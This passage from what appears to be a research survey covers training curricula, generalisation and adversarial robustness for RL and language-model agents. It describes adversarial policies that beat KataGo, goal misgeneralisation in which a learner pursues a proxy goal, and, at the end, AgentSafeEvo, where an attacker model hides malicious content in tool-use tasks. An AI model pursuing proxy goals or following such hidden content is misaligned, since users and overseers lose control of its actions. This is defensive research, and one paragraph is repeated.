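*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the right design. To help an agent recognise impossible tasks, the researchers built pairs of tasks with the same instruction, one feasible and one not. They kept the model's weights fixed and improved the software around it, including its prompts and tools. The extra tasks came from one of three sources: a designer that ignored failures, one that used only the original agent's failures, and one that used fresh failures in each round.

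| Source of extra tasks | Impossible tasks recognised | Both tasks in a pair handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| Original agent's failures | 78.3 | 73.3 |
| Fresh failures each round | 83.3 | 70.0 |

With only 60 pairs, original and fresh failures differ by three impossible tasks in one direction and two pairs in the other. Fresh failures clearly led by ten points in recognising impossible tasks on the training pool, but the fresh-failures version had practised on those tasks.

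For trained weights, the smallest useful step would be to repeat the Terminal-Bench comparison with the same scheduler for the co-evolved tasks. A full experiment would keep the designer, seed tasks and checks fixed and vary two things separately. The designer would work from no failures, the original learner's failures, the current learner's failures or, as a control for targeting, another model's failures. The learner would then train on each set of tasks either in random order or through the scheduler. Each version would need several training runs and the same total number of rollouts, including those used for diagnosis. The researchers would use separate tasks to choose checkpoints and continue training until the learner rarely failed the seed tasks.

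If the Tencent researchers are right, tasks written without the learner should give better results late in training even when every version uses the scheduler, but if their result came from the ordering, that advantage should disappear.

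## Does variety in training carry over to unseen environments?

An agent eventually has to work in environments it never trained on, and robustness here means performing well in them. An unseen environment may be a new instance of something familiar, such as another maze with the same rules. It may be a new kind of task, as when an agent trained on household chores has to shop online. It may also be the physical world, after training only in simulation. An agent that handles new instances of a familiar task can still fail at new kinds of tasks or in the physical world.

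### New levels of the same game

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, ran the classic experiment on whether variety in training carries over to new instances. They built Procgen, the set of 16 video games later used to test PLR, and trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so only the number of levels varied.

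The generalisation gap is an agent's average return on its training levels minus its average on unseen ones. Small training sets produced large gaps in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Beyond a certain size, larger sets often raised scores on the training levels too, whereas in supervised learning more data usually makes the training set harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels acts as an implicit curriculum.

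They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. The agents learned to get through the first several levels, but when the levels came in random order, the agents showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, looked for signs of memorisation in such agents. They trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, then used a simple classifier to identify the current level from the agent's internal representation. The classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. An agent that recognises a level can repeat the actions that worked there without learning the game.

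The number of levels limits how much this can matter. For *n* training levels,

generalisation gap ≤ √(2*D*²*I*/*n*),

where *D* is the width of the range of possible returns and *I* measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which level it is playing. *I* can't exceed the natural logarithm of *n*. Even an agent that recognises every level therefore has a gap of at most 23% of the range with 200 levels, and 4% with 10,000.

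The same reasoning helps explain why PLR improved results on unseen levels. A critic can predict returns perfectly on every training level only if it can distinguish the levels. PLR replays well-predicted levels less often, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 35% when agents trained this way.

### From simulation to a robot hand

A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, so developers vary the simulated physics over a range that they hope includes reality. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI automated the choice of ranges. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single simulated environment based on measurements of the robot. It repeatedly sets one parameter, such as friction or the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tests the policy. The range widens if the policy does well there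 and narrows if it does badly.

The researchers tested policies on a real five-fingered hand, with ten trials each. In one task the hand turned a block to a series of target positions. In the other it manipulated a Rubik's cube, following moves computed by ordinary software. The table gives the average number of successful moves, up to a maximum of 50.

| Randomisation | Block, simulation | Block, real hand | Rubik's cube, real hand |
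|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Automatic, two weeks | 40.5 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Automatic, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 26.8 |

The first two rows are a fair comparison because only the randomisation differs. The two policies handled the block almost equally well in simulation, so their simulation results did not predict the difference on the real hand. The last row also reflects months of training with more computing power.

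Ranges set by hand can work. An older policy, trained with ranges that the team had carefully tuned, averaged 18.8 with the block, but it averaged 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again after changing the hand and the simulation.

A full scramble of the Rubik's cube takes 43 moves, and performing one is as hard as undoing it. With a cube whose sensors reported the angles of its faces, the best policy completed half a scramble in six of ten trials and a full scramble in two. With cameras alone, it completed half a scramble twice and never completed a full one.

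Part of the policy's success came from adapting during a trial. In simulation, its first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds. When the researchers erased its memory partway through a trial, the policy slowed down and then recovered. They could also predict from its memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Varied training had apparently taught the policy to infer properties of the hand and cube as it handled them.

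### Adapting to new tasks in XLand

DeepMind took this idea further with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). An XLand task combines a game, a physical layout and sometimes other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, added rules about objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some tasks hide these rules, so an agent has to experiment to find them.

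The team's agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task. It keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts, and its weights stay fixed during testing. Extra attempts improved its score on more than 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. On 30 tasks designed by people, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the humans reported lag that may have lowered their scores.

Here too, agents trained on a more varied pool of tasks did better. Those trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks outperformed those trained on a pool of 200 million, most clearly on the tasks they found hardest, and the larger of two models benefited more from the larger pool. Curricula also helped. PLR worked better than a simpler filter, and both worked much better than uniform sampling.

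AdA's failures show what this variety didn't cover. One hand-designed task requires the player to use one object as a tool to move another. Humans could do this but AdA couldn't, and such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so success on them is mostly evidence that AdA can handle new combinations of familiar parts.

### Kinetix and the value of a head start

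In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tried to cover a wider range of tasks with a single rule. In a two-dimensional physics simulation, the agent controls motors and thrusters and must make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. Depending on the shapes and joints, a level can involve a walking robot, a grasping arm or a pinball machine. They trained agents on tens of millions of random levels and tested them on 74 designed by hand.

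The agents solved most of the small test levels without further training, but fewer of the medium ones. Progress on large levels was slow and uneven, perhaps because a large random level is more likely to be impossible. The researchers chose training levels by learnability. In preliminary runs, PLR and ACCEL did no better than training on random levels, so their advantage in mazes may not extend to much more varied tasks.

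The general agent was most useful as a starting point for further training. In one level, a car has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the goal in a billion steps. The general agent succeeded about 5% of the time without having seen the level, and those few successes were enough for brief further training to make it reliable. Prior training turned failure into success like this on only two of the 74 levels. More often it just made learning faster, and on at least one level it made learning slower. Tests that give an agent no practice on the new task can miss this benefit, because a 5% success rate looks little better than failure.

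### Language-model agents trained in one environment

A language model starts with broad knowledge, so training it in one environment can also damage what it could already do elsewhere. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one environment at a time and tested it in four: ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). The table shows success rates in per cent.

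| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Training in one environment raised the agent's score there by 20 to 61 points and lowered its score in every other one. Training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score more than training in Sokoban did, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld involve much the same kind of manipulation. Liu and colleagues suggest that training preserves general ability better in environments that show more information on screen and require longer plans, but four environments are too few to establish that.

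They tested one part of this explanation by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to half of the training rollouts. For the model in the table, this raised the combined score in the other environments by 6% to 33%. But it mostly just reduced the damage from training, since only one of the nine scores they measured this way ended up above the starting model's.

The starting model had also learned by imitation from examples of every environment except Sokoban, which helped preserve its scores in those environments when it was trained on another. Training on Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0 in an earlier version without imitation, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 in the version with it. The Sokoban score became more fragile. After training in ALFWorld, it rose slightly in the earlier version but fell by almost a third in the version with imitation.

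### More environments or more tasks?

In their work on RLVE, Zeng and colleagues found that enlarging the collection of training environments consistently improved results on environments outside it. To show that variety caused such an improvement, a study has to hold the amount of training data fixed.

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) tests the effect of variety by dividing a fixed number of tasks among different numbers of simulated apps. With 128 to 512 tasks, 32 apps generally gave worse results than 8 or 16. When 128 tasks are divided among 32 apps, each app gets only four, which is probably too few for an agent to learn how the app works. Variety helped more as the number of tasks grew. A developer with a small budget may therefore do better with fewer environments and more practice in each.

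*POSEIDON* (2026) fixes the number of demonstrations, their average difficulty and the mix of task types, and varies only how many scientific code repositories the environments come from. Training on more repositories consistently improved a 35-billion-parameter model's scores on four benchmarks. However, the model learned by imitation, and all four benchmarks test scientific or medical work. *DIVE* (2026) also reports that adding variety helped tool-using agents more than adding data, and that reinforcement learning produced larger gains when the training data were diverse.

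These gains could still come from benchmarks that resemble the training tasks, as could EnvScaler's results on τ²-bench. *CrossEnv* (2026) tests this by sorting benchmark tasks by similarity to its training data. Its models improved on average even on the least similar tasks in each benchmark, and greater similarity did not consistently bring larger gains. Its 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also improved on tasks needing up to 28 tool calls, twice as many as the longest training tasks, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model began to decline on the longer tasks late in training.

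Transfer to a different domain is harder to find. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a Llama model trained on 20,000 synthetic coding problems from four environments did better at mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems. But the two sets of problems differed in origin as well as variety, so the comparison doesn't show which of these led to the better result.

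*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) varies one feature of a small agent's first set of tasks, such as the number of layouts, and measures how much performance drops when the agent moves to a second set. With enough variety, the drop nearly disappeared. In a separate control task, increasing the number of training variants from one to 1,000 only roughly halved the drop.

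Researchers also mean different things by variety. One study varies the apps, another the repositories, and a third the layouts. Without a common measure, nobody can say how much variety is enough for a given purpose. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) therefore selects a well-spread subset from a pool of 200 environments instead of assuming that every added environment helps.

### When a curriculum distorts the odds

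A curriculum can also make a learner worse at the tasks that matter, because it changes how often the learner sees each situation. Suppose a learner has to guess whether a hidden coin is heads or tails, and the coin really lands heads 80% of the time. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The designer can build levels where the coin is heads and levels where it is tails.

| Policy | Return on heads levels | Return on tails levels | Largest regret | Return at the real odds |
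|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Always tails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Guess evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

While the learner calls heads, only tails levels produce regret, so a regret-seeking designer builds those. The learner then switches to tails, and the designer switches to heads levels. If this cycle ever settles, the learner calls each side half the time. This is optimal under minimax regret, but it scores 0.5 in the real world, where always calling heads would score 0.8.

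The distortion is harmless if the learner can see the coin before it calls, because it then learns to call what it sees, whatever the odds. Similarly, suppose a customer-service agent handles fraud badly, so its designer makes most refund claims in training fraudulent. The extra practice is useful if the agent can check purchase records, but otherwise the agent may learn to refuse honest customers.

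*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis et al., 2022) calls this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. Its version of the coin is a choice between two fruits at the end of up to eight rooms. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3 when it is, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and gives a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana is best, with an average return of 3.0, compared with 2.1 for always choosing the apple.

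Robust PLR did worst in this game because its curriculum kept changing which fruit was usually correct. Random levels had the real odds but didn't help the learner with the rooms, and the learner's return levelled off at about 1. The solution was to let the curriculum choose the rooms but to draw the correct fruit at its real odds. The learner then solved more complicated layouts and came to prefer the banana.

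### Practising rare events without expecting them

Keeping events at their natural frequency works less well when the agent needs practice with a rare one. A self-driving car that sees ice only as often as it naturally occurs may never learn to handle it, but if the car trains mostly on ice, it may drive too slowly on dry roads. Jiang and colleagues designed a method called SAMPLR to avoid both problems.

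SAMPLR lets the curriculum determine which situations the learner reaches but corrects the outcomes it trains on there. At each step, it uses what the learner has observed so far to calculate the real-world probabilities of everything still hidden. It then resamples the hidden details from those probabilities, simulates the learner's action and trains on the result. In the coin game, even if the curriculum contained only tails levels, the learner's reward would come from a new toss with an 80% chance of heads, so calling tails would earn only 0.2 on average.

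The researchers tested this in a racing game with invisible patches of ice. Under the assumed real conditions, about 6% of the track is icy on average. The table gives average returns on Formula One tracks over ten training runs.

| Ice on the track | Random levels | Robust PLR | PLR with ice at real odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conditions | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
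| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR matched the best method in ordinary conditions and did much better on very icy tracks. Ordinary PLR had trained its agent on too little ice, even though it is meant to find difficult tracks. Dry tracks allow higher returns, so mistakes on them probably produced more regret.

The method needs a simulator that can return to any state, and the developer has to know the real odds. A card game meets both conditions. For an agent that will deal with the public, perhaps nobody knows how often each kind of request occurs.

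### Staying close to real examples

A developer often has some real examples instead of known odds. Garcin and colleagues studied this case in mazes where green moss is more common near the goal and orange lava far from it. The learner sees only its immediate surroundings, so it does best by following the moss. If a designer scatters tiles at random, the moss no longer indicates where the goal is, and the learner learns to ignore it.

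DRED starts with 512 example levels and works as follows:

1. Train a generative network on the examples, so that it learns which arrangements are typical.
2. Create new levels by blending pairs of examples inside the network.
3. Add a new level to the buffer if its score is high enough and the learner has solved it at least once.
4. Train mainly on the original examples at first, and gradually use more of the new levels.

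Learners trained with DRED had 1.2 times the return of the next best method on 2,048 unseen levels of the same kind. They succeeded about twice as often on levels that almost never occur among the examples, and solved three times as many mazes when the mazes had nine times the area.

Random levels, robust PLR and ACCEL all had small generalisation gaps in this experiment because they did badly on both the original examples and unseen levels. A small gap is therefore evidence of robustness only if the scores are also good. Garcin and colleagues propose a second measure, the learner's average return on the levels its curriculum selects minus its average return over all the training examples. This difference shows when a learner has become good at the wrong distribution.

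Much of the benefit may not require a generative network. When the researchers replaced the network with ACCEL's random edits but still introduced new levels gradually, the result beat every method except DRED. Starting ACCEL from the 512 examples without the gradual introduction was not enough, because its edits quickly moved the training levels away from the originals. The easiest precaution is therefore to keep real tasks in the mixture, especially early in training. This works only if those tasks represent what the agent will later face. The experiments also cover only grid mazes.

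## Does adversarial generation make an agent robust?

Keeping real tasks in the mixture prepares an agent for the situations it will usually meet. Robustness can also mean, more strictly, performing acceptably in the worst case or against an opponent that looks for weaknesses. An agent can do well on thousands of unseen levels without being robust in this sense, because a random sample rarely includes the few levels that would defeat it. Adversarial generation searches for those levels during training.

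### A second agent that pushes

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots while a second network, the adversary, pushed them. They reasoned that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the extra friction acts like a drag on the robot's feet. A robot that can cope with any push should therefore cope with unfamiliar friction.

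The learner and the adversary train in turns, each while the other is held fixed. The adversary's reward is the negative of the learner's. The adversary can push only at certain points, such as a hopping robot's foot, and a limit on its force sets how hard the training is. Pinto and colleagues warn that a very strong adversary makes learning unstable and can prevent the learner from ever succeeding. Dennis and colleagues later saw this happen when their minimax designer held a hopping robot's reward at zero.

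The adversaries found sensible tactics. When a robot was balancing a pole on a fast-moving cart, the adversary pushed the pole in the same direction, so the cart had to speed up even more or let the pole fall.

In four tasks, learners trained this way earned a higher average reward than learners trained without an adversary, even when nothing pushed them during the test. The best single policy's reward rose in only two tasks, from 5,093 to 5,444 for a running robot and from 5,418 to 5,854 for a two-legged walker. Adversarial training also helped when the researchers changed a robot's mass or friction, or trained a new adversary against the finished policy. However, the comparison learners had trained with no disturbance, so random pushes might have given some of the same benefit.

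Later tests were less favourable. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), driving policies trained by this method earned about as little reward as the baseline once a new adversary learned to disturb their steering and acceleration. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) attributes unstable training to adversaries that learn faster than the learner and become too aggressive.

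An adversary rewarded for the learner's failure can also succeed without finding a weakness. In a cooperative game, it can refuse to play, much as an adversary that designs the environment can wall off the goal. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that such an adversary reduced every partner's reward to zero by collecting no coins. Adversaries restricted to rational play found real weaknesses instead.

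A robustness test's result also depends on which adversary the tester uses. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test of six defences against 432 versions of one attack. The strongest 5% of these versions were largely different for each defence. A defence can therefore look robust only because nobody has tuned an attack against it.

### What minimax regret promises

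Minimax regret limits the learner's largest regret, but only on levels that the designer can express. If the designer can only arrange walls, the learner's regret on a slippery floor has no guaranteed limit. The guarantee also requires an equilibrium, which training may never reach.

The regret guarantee covers only the levels that the designer can express. If a designer can only arrange walls, the guarantee puts no limit on the learner's regret on a slippery floor. It also holds only at an equilibrium, which training may never reach.

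Even at an equilibrium, the learner can suffer large losses if no policy does well on every level. Suppose a robot reaches a bridge in fog and can't tell whether the bridge is sound. Crossing a sound bridge earns a reward of 10, falling through a broken one earns −10, and a detour always earns 4.

| Policy | Return if sound | Return if broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 10 | −10 | 14 |
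| Always take the detour | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Cross 30% of the time | 5.8 | −0.2 | 4.2 |

Minimax regret selects the last policy, which falls through a broken bridge in 30% of attempts. A developer who mainly wants to avoid falls would choose the detour, which has the highest worst-case return.

The limit described in 4.2 then applies to every other level too. Giving the designer more power therefore extends the guarantee to more levels but can weaken it and cause regret stagnation, as in the T-mazes. For example, when Beukman and colleagues let the designer blindfold the learner, robust PLR trained almost entirely on blindfolded mazes. The learner trained with robust PLR still solved many ordinary mazes, but fewer than one trained with ReMiDi.

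### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go should be a favourable case for worst-case robustness, because the best programs far outplay people and an opponent can only make legal moves. Programs such as KataGo, the strongest open-source one, learn mainly through self-play. Self-play has a theoretical guarantee similar to that of a regret-based designer, which these programs don't use. At an equilibrium, a program that plays each colour equally often wins at least half its games on average, whatever the opponent does.

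*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that KataGo was far from such an equilibrium. The researchers froze KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won over 99% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it still won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays at a superhuman level.

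The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by luring the program into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Human experts can use the same strategy to beat many superhuman Go programs.

Since amateurs can beat the adversary, a better policy could have won nearly all these games, so KataGo's regret against the adversary was close to the maximum. Self-play could in principle have produced the adversary's strategy, because it uses only legal moves. The weakness therefore comes from training that stopped short of an equilibrium, not from a limit on what the opponent could do in training.

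### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Hand-made positions.** KataGo's developer started a small fraction of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained the ring pattern.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.
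- **A different network.** They trained a new program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that most Go programs use.

The original adversary won few or no games against any of these programs. New attackers trained against the finished programs did much better:

| Defence | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
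| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

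The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the organisation that led the study. The May 2024 version of KataGo had also trained on positions from both attacks that beat the December version.

Tseng and colleagues judge robustness by whether a program avoids blunders that a person wouldn't make, how much computation an attacker needs, and whether extra search overcomes the attack. None of the programs avoided such blunders. The attacker that won 91% of games used 6% of the computation used to train its victim, and the separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5%. Extra search helped greatly against the separately trained attacker but much less against the last one in the series.

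After nine rounds, the defended program could beat every earlier attacker with enough search, but new variations on the ring still beat it. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against. The program seems to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general idea behind them.

Training against a fixed attack took little computation, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited how many the program could practise on. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a much larger collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. They also suggest using methods that maintain many strategies instead of training against one opponent.

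*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, describes a later network that alternates transformer and convolutional layers. In 24 recorded games by the original adversary, the estimated probability of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. The defences in the 2024 study also did well against that adversary, so this result doesn't show how the new network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

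### When a learner pursues the wrong goal

The Go programs were playing to win and failed, but a learner can also competently pursue the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a learner picks up a proxy, a different goal that led to the same behaviour in training, and keeps pursuing it where it conflicts with the intended goal. Unlike in many cases of reward hacking, the reward may be correct throughout.

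In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a mouse in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as looking for the cheese.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes and somewhere else in the other 1%. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of its average return, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may well produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an approximately optimal policy can pursue a proxy goal when the share of levels that separate the proxy from the true goal is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

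A regret-based designer doesn't have to keep the original proportions of mazes. About ten in 1,000 random mazes have the cheese outside the corner. Once the mouse reliably reaches the corner, those ten are the main source of regret, so the designer can replay them until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. The second theorem shows that a policy within 0.02 of minimax regret is also within 0.02 of the best average return on any mixture of levels in the designer's range. This assumes the policy can see the whole level. Otherwise, the limit also has to allow for the regret that no policy can avoid.

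The researchers tested this in three kinds of maze, varying the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. With domain randomisation, the learner needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in two of the three environments, and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. The strongest combination, ACCEL with the true best return for each level, worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested.

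PLR and ACCEL failed when separating levels were too rare for the designer to find. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a separating one. With edits that could, ACCEL succeeded even when the original generator never produced separating levels.

Poor estimates of regret also caused failures. In the third environment, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Ordinary training levels have three keys and ten chests, so every key is valuable. The separating levels have ten keys and three chests, and a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting spares. The practical regret estimate is the highest return so far on a level minus the learner's current average return. If the mouse could open three chests but has opened exactly one on every attempt, its true regret is two chests but its estimated regret is zero.

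The designer therefore missed these levels, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Editing levels seems to have worsened the result, because it let ACCEL search more widely for levels that only appeared to have high regret.

The method also needs a correct reward on levels where the cheese is not in the corner. If the verifier rewards the mouse for reaching the corner even there, going to the corner produces no regret and the designer has nothing to correct.

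### Language models that write environments and policies

*COvolve* follows the suggestion to maintain many strategies. GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the policies as Python programs, and the system keeps all the ones it selects. Each round has four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 writes several variations of the latest policy, and the system keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
2. The system runs every saved policy in every saved environment.
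3. It calculates how often to use each policy so that the lowest expected success rate across the environments is as high as possible.
4. GPT-5.2 writes several variations of the newest environment, and the system keeps the one where this mixture does worst.

Suppose an old policy succeeds 90% of the time in an old maze and 10% in a new one, while a new policy succeeds 30% of the time in the old maze and 70% in the new one. If the agent picks a policy at random before each attempt, choosing the old one a third of the time, it succeeds 50% of the time in both mazes. This protects against forgetting, because the agent would succeed only 30% of the time in the old maze if it always used the new policy. But an agent that could recognise the maze and choose the better policy would succeed 90% of the time in the old maze and 70% in the new one.

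The researchers then tested the policies in three standard mazes and an unfamiliar town in a driving simulator:

| Test | Latest policy | All policies equally often | Calculated mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-room maze | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a key and door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The mixture did not hurt performance in these tests, but it helped only in the town, and the averages come from two runs of the system. The test mazes were also much simpler than the generated ones, so perfect scores on them are weak evidence of worst-case performance.

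The designer's objective is minimax return, which rewards it for building impossible environments. The researchers wrote helper functions that keep the environments feasible, and they suggest that future versions use minimax regret.

### Attackers that write tasks for an agent

In *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a language model learns to attack another model that uses tools. The attacker writes a complete task, including the user's request, the tools, and the tools' outputs, and may hide malicious content in any of these. The defender should do the legitimate part of the task without causing harm. Both models start from Qwen3-8B.

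A larger model judges each rollout. The defender receives +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for usefulness, so refusing everything doesn't earn the maximum reward. For a wholly harmful request, a safe refusal counts as useful. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward.

Like other minimax rewards, this one favours tasks that the defender has no chance of solving, from which it learns nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore train both models with more weight on tasks where the defender's rewards vary. Hopeless tasks then have less influence on the attacker's training, but the attacker is still rewarded for writing them.

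The table compares the original model with defenders trained against either a fixed attacker or one that kept learning. Lower scores are better in the first four rows and higher scores in the rest.

| Measure | Original model | Fixed attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.1 | 31.0 | 17.8 |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 22.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
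| MCP Security Bench, attack success | 60.4 | 38.6 | 31.3 |
| AgentDojo, usefulness under attack | 53.6 | 61.4 | 66.5 |
| BFCLv3, function calls | 66.1 | 66.7 | 66.0 |
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 30.3 | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| ToolHop, multi-step tool use | 21.8 | 39.4 | 48.0 |

The full system made the agent safer without clearly reducing its ordinary performance. The fixed-attacker version also lacked the task weights, so the attacker's learning doesn't explain all of the full system's advantage over that version. Training with a learning attacker but without those weights still reduced attack success on Agent-SafetyBench to 22.9% and raised the ALFWorld score to 36.7.

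When the researchers applied the weights only to the attacker's training, attack success on Agent-SafetyBench fell further, to 14.1%, but the ALFWorld score dropped to 29.1, slightly below the original model's. A developer who chose the version with the lowest attack success on Agent-SafetyBench would lose all the improvement in household tasks.

The defender was much less robust against the attacker it trained with than the public benchmarks suggest. On tasks built from 100 scenarios that neither model had trained on, the final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original model and 49.8% against the final defender. The attacker's success rate also rose against models it never trained with, from 43.7% to 80.7% against Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5.

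The attacker's 49.8% success rate may still understate the defender's weakness, because both models stopped training at the same time. The Go researchers froze each defended program and then trained an attacker against it. The same test here would show how much higher the success rate could go.
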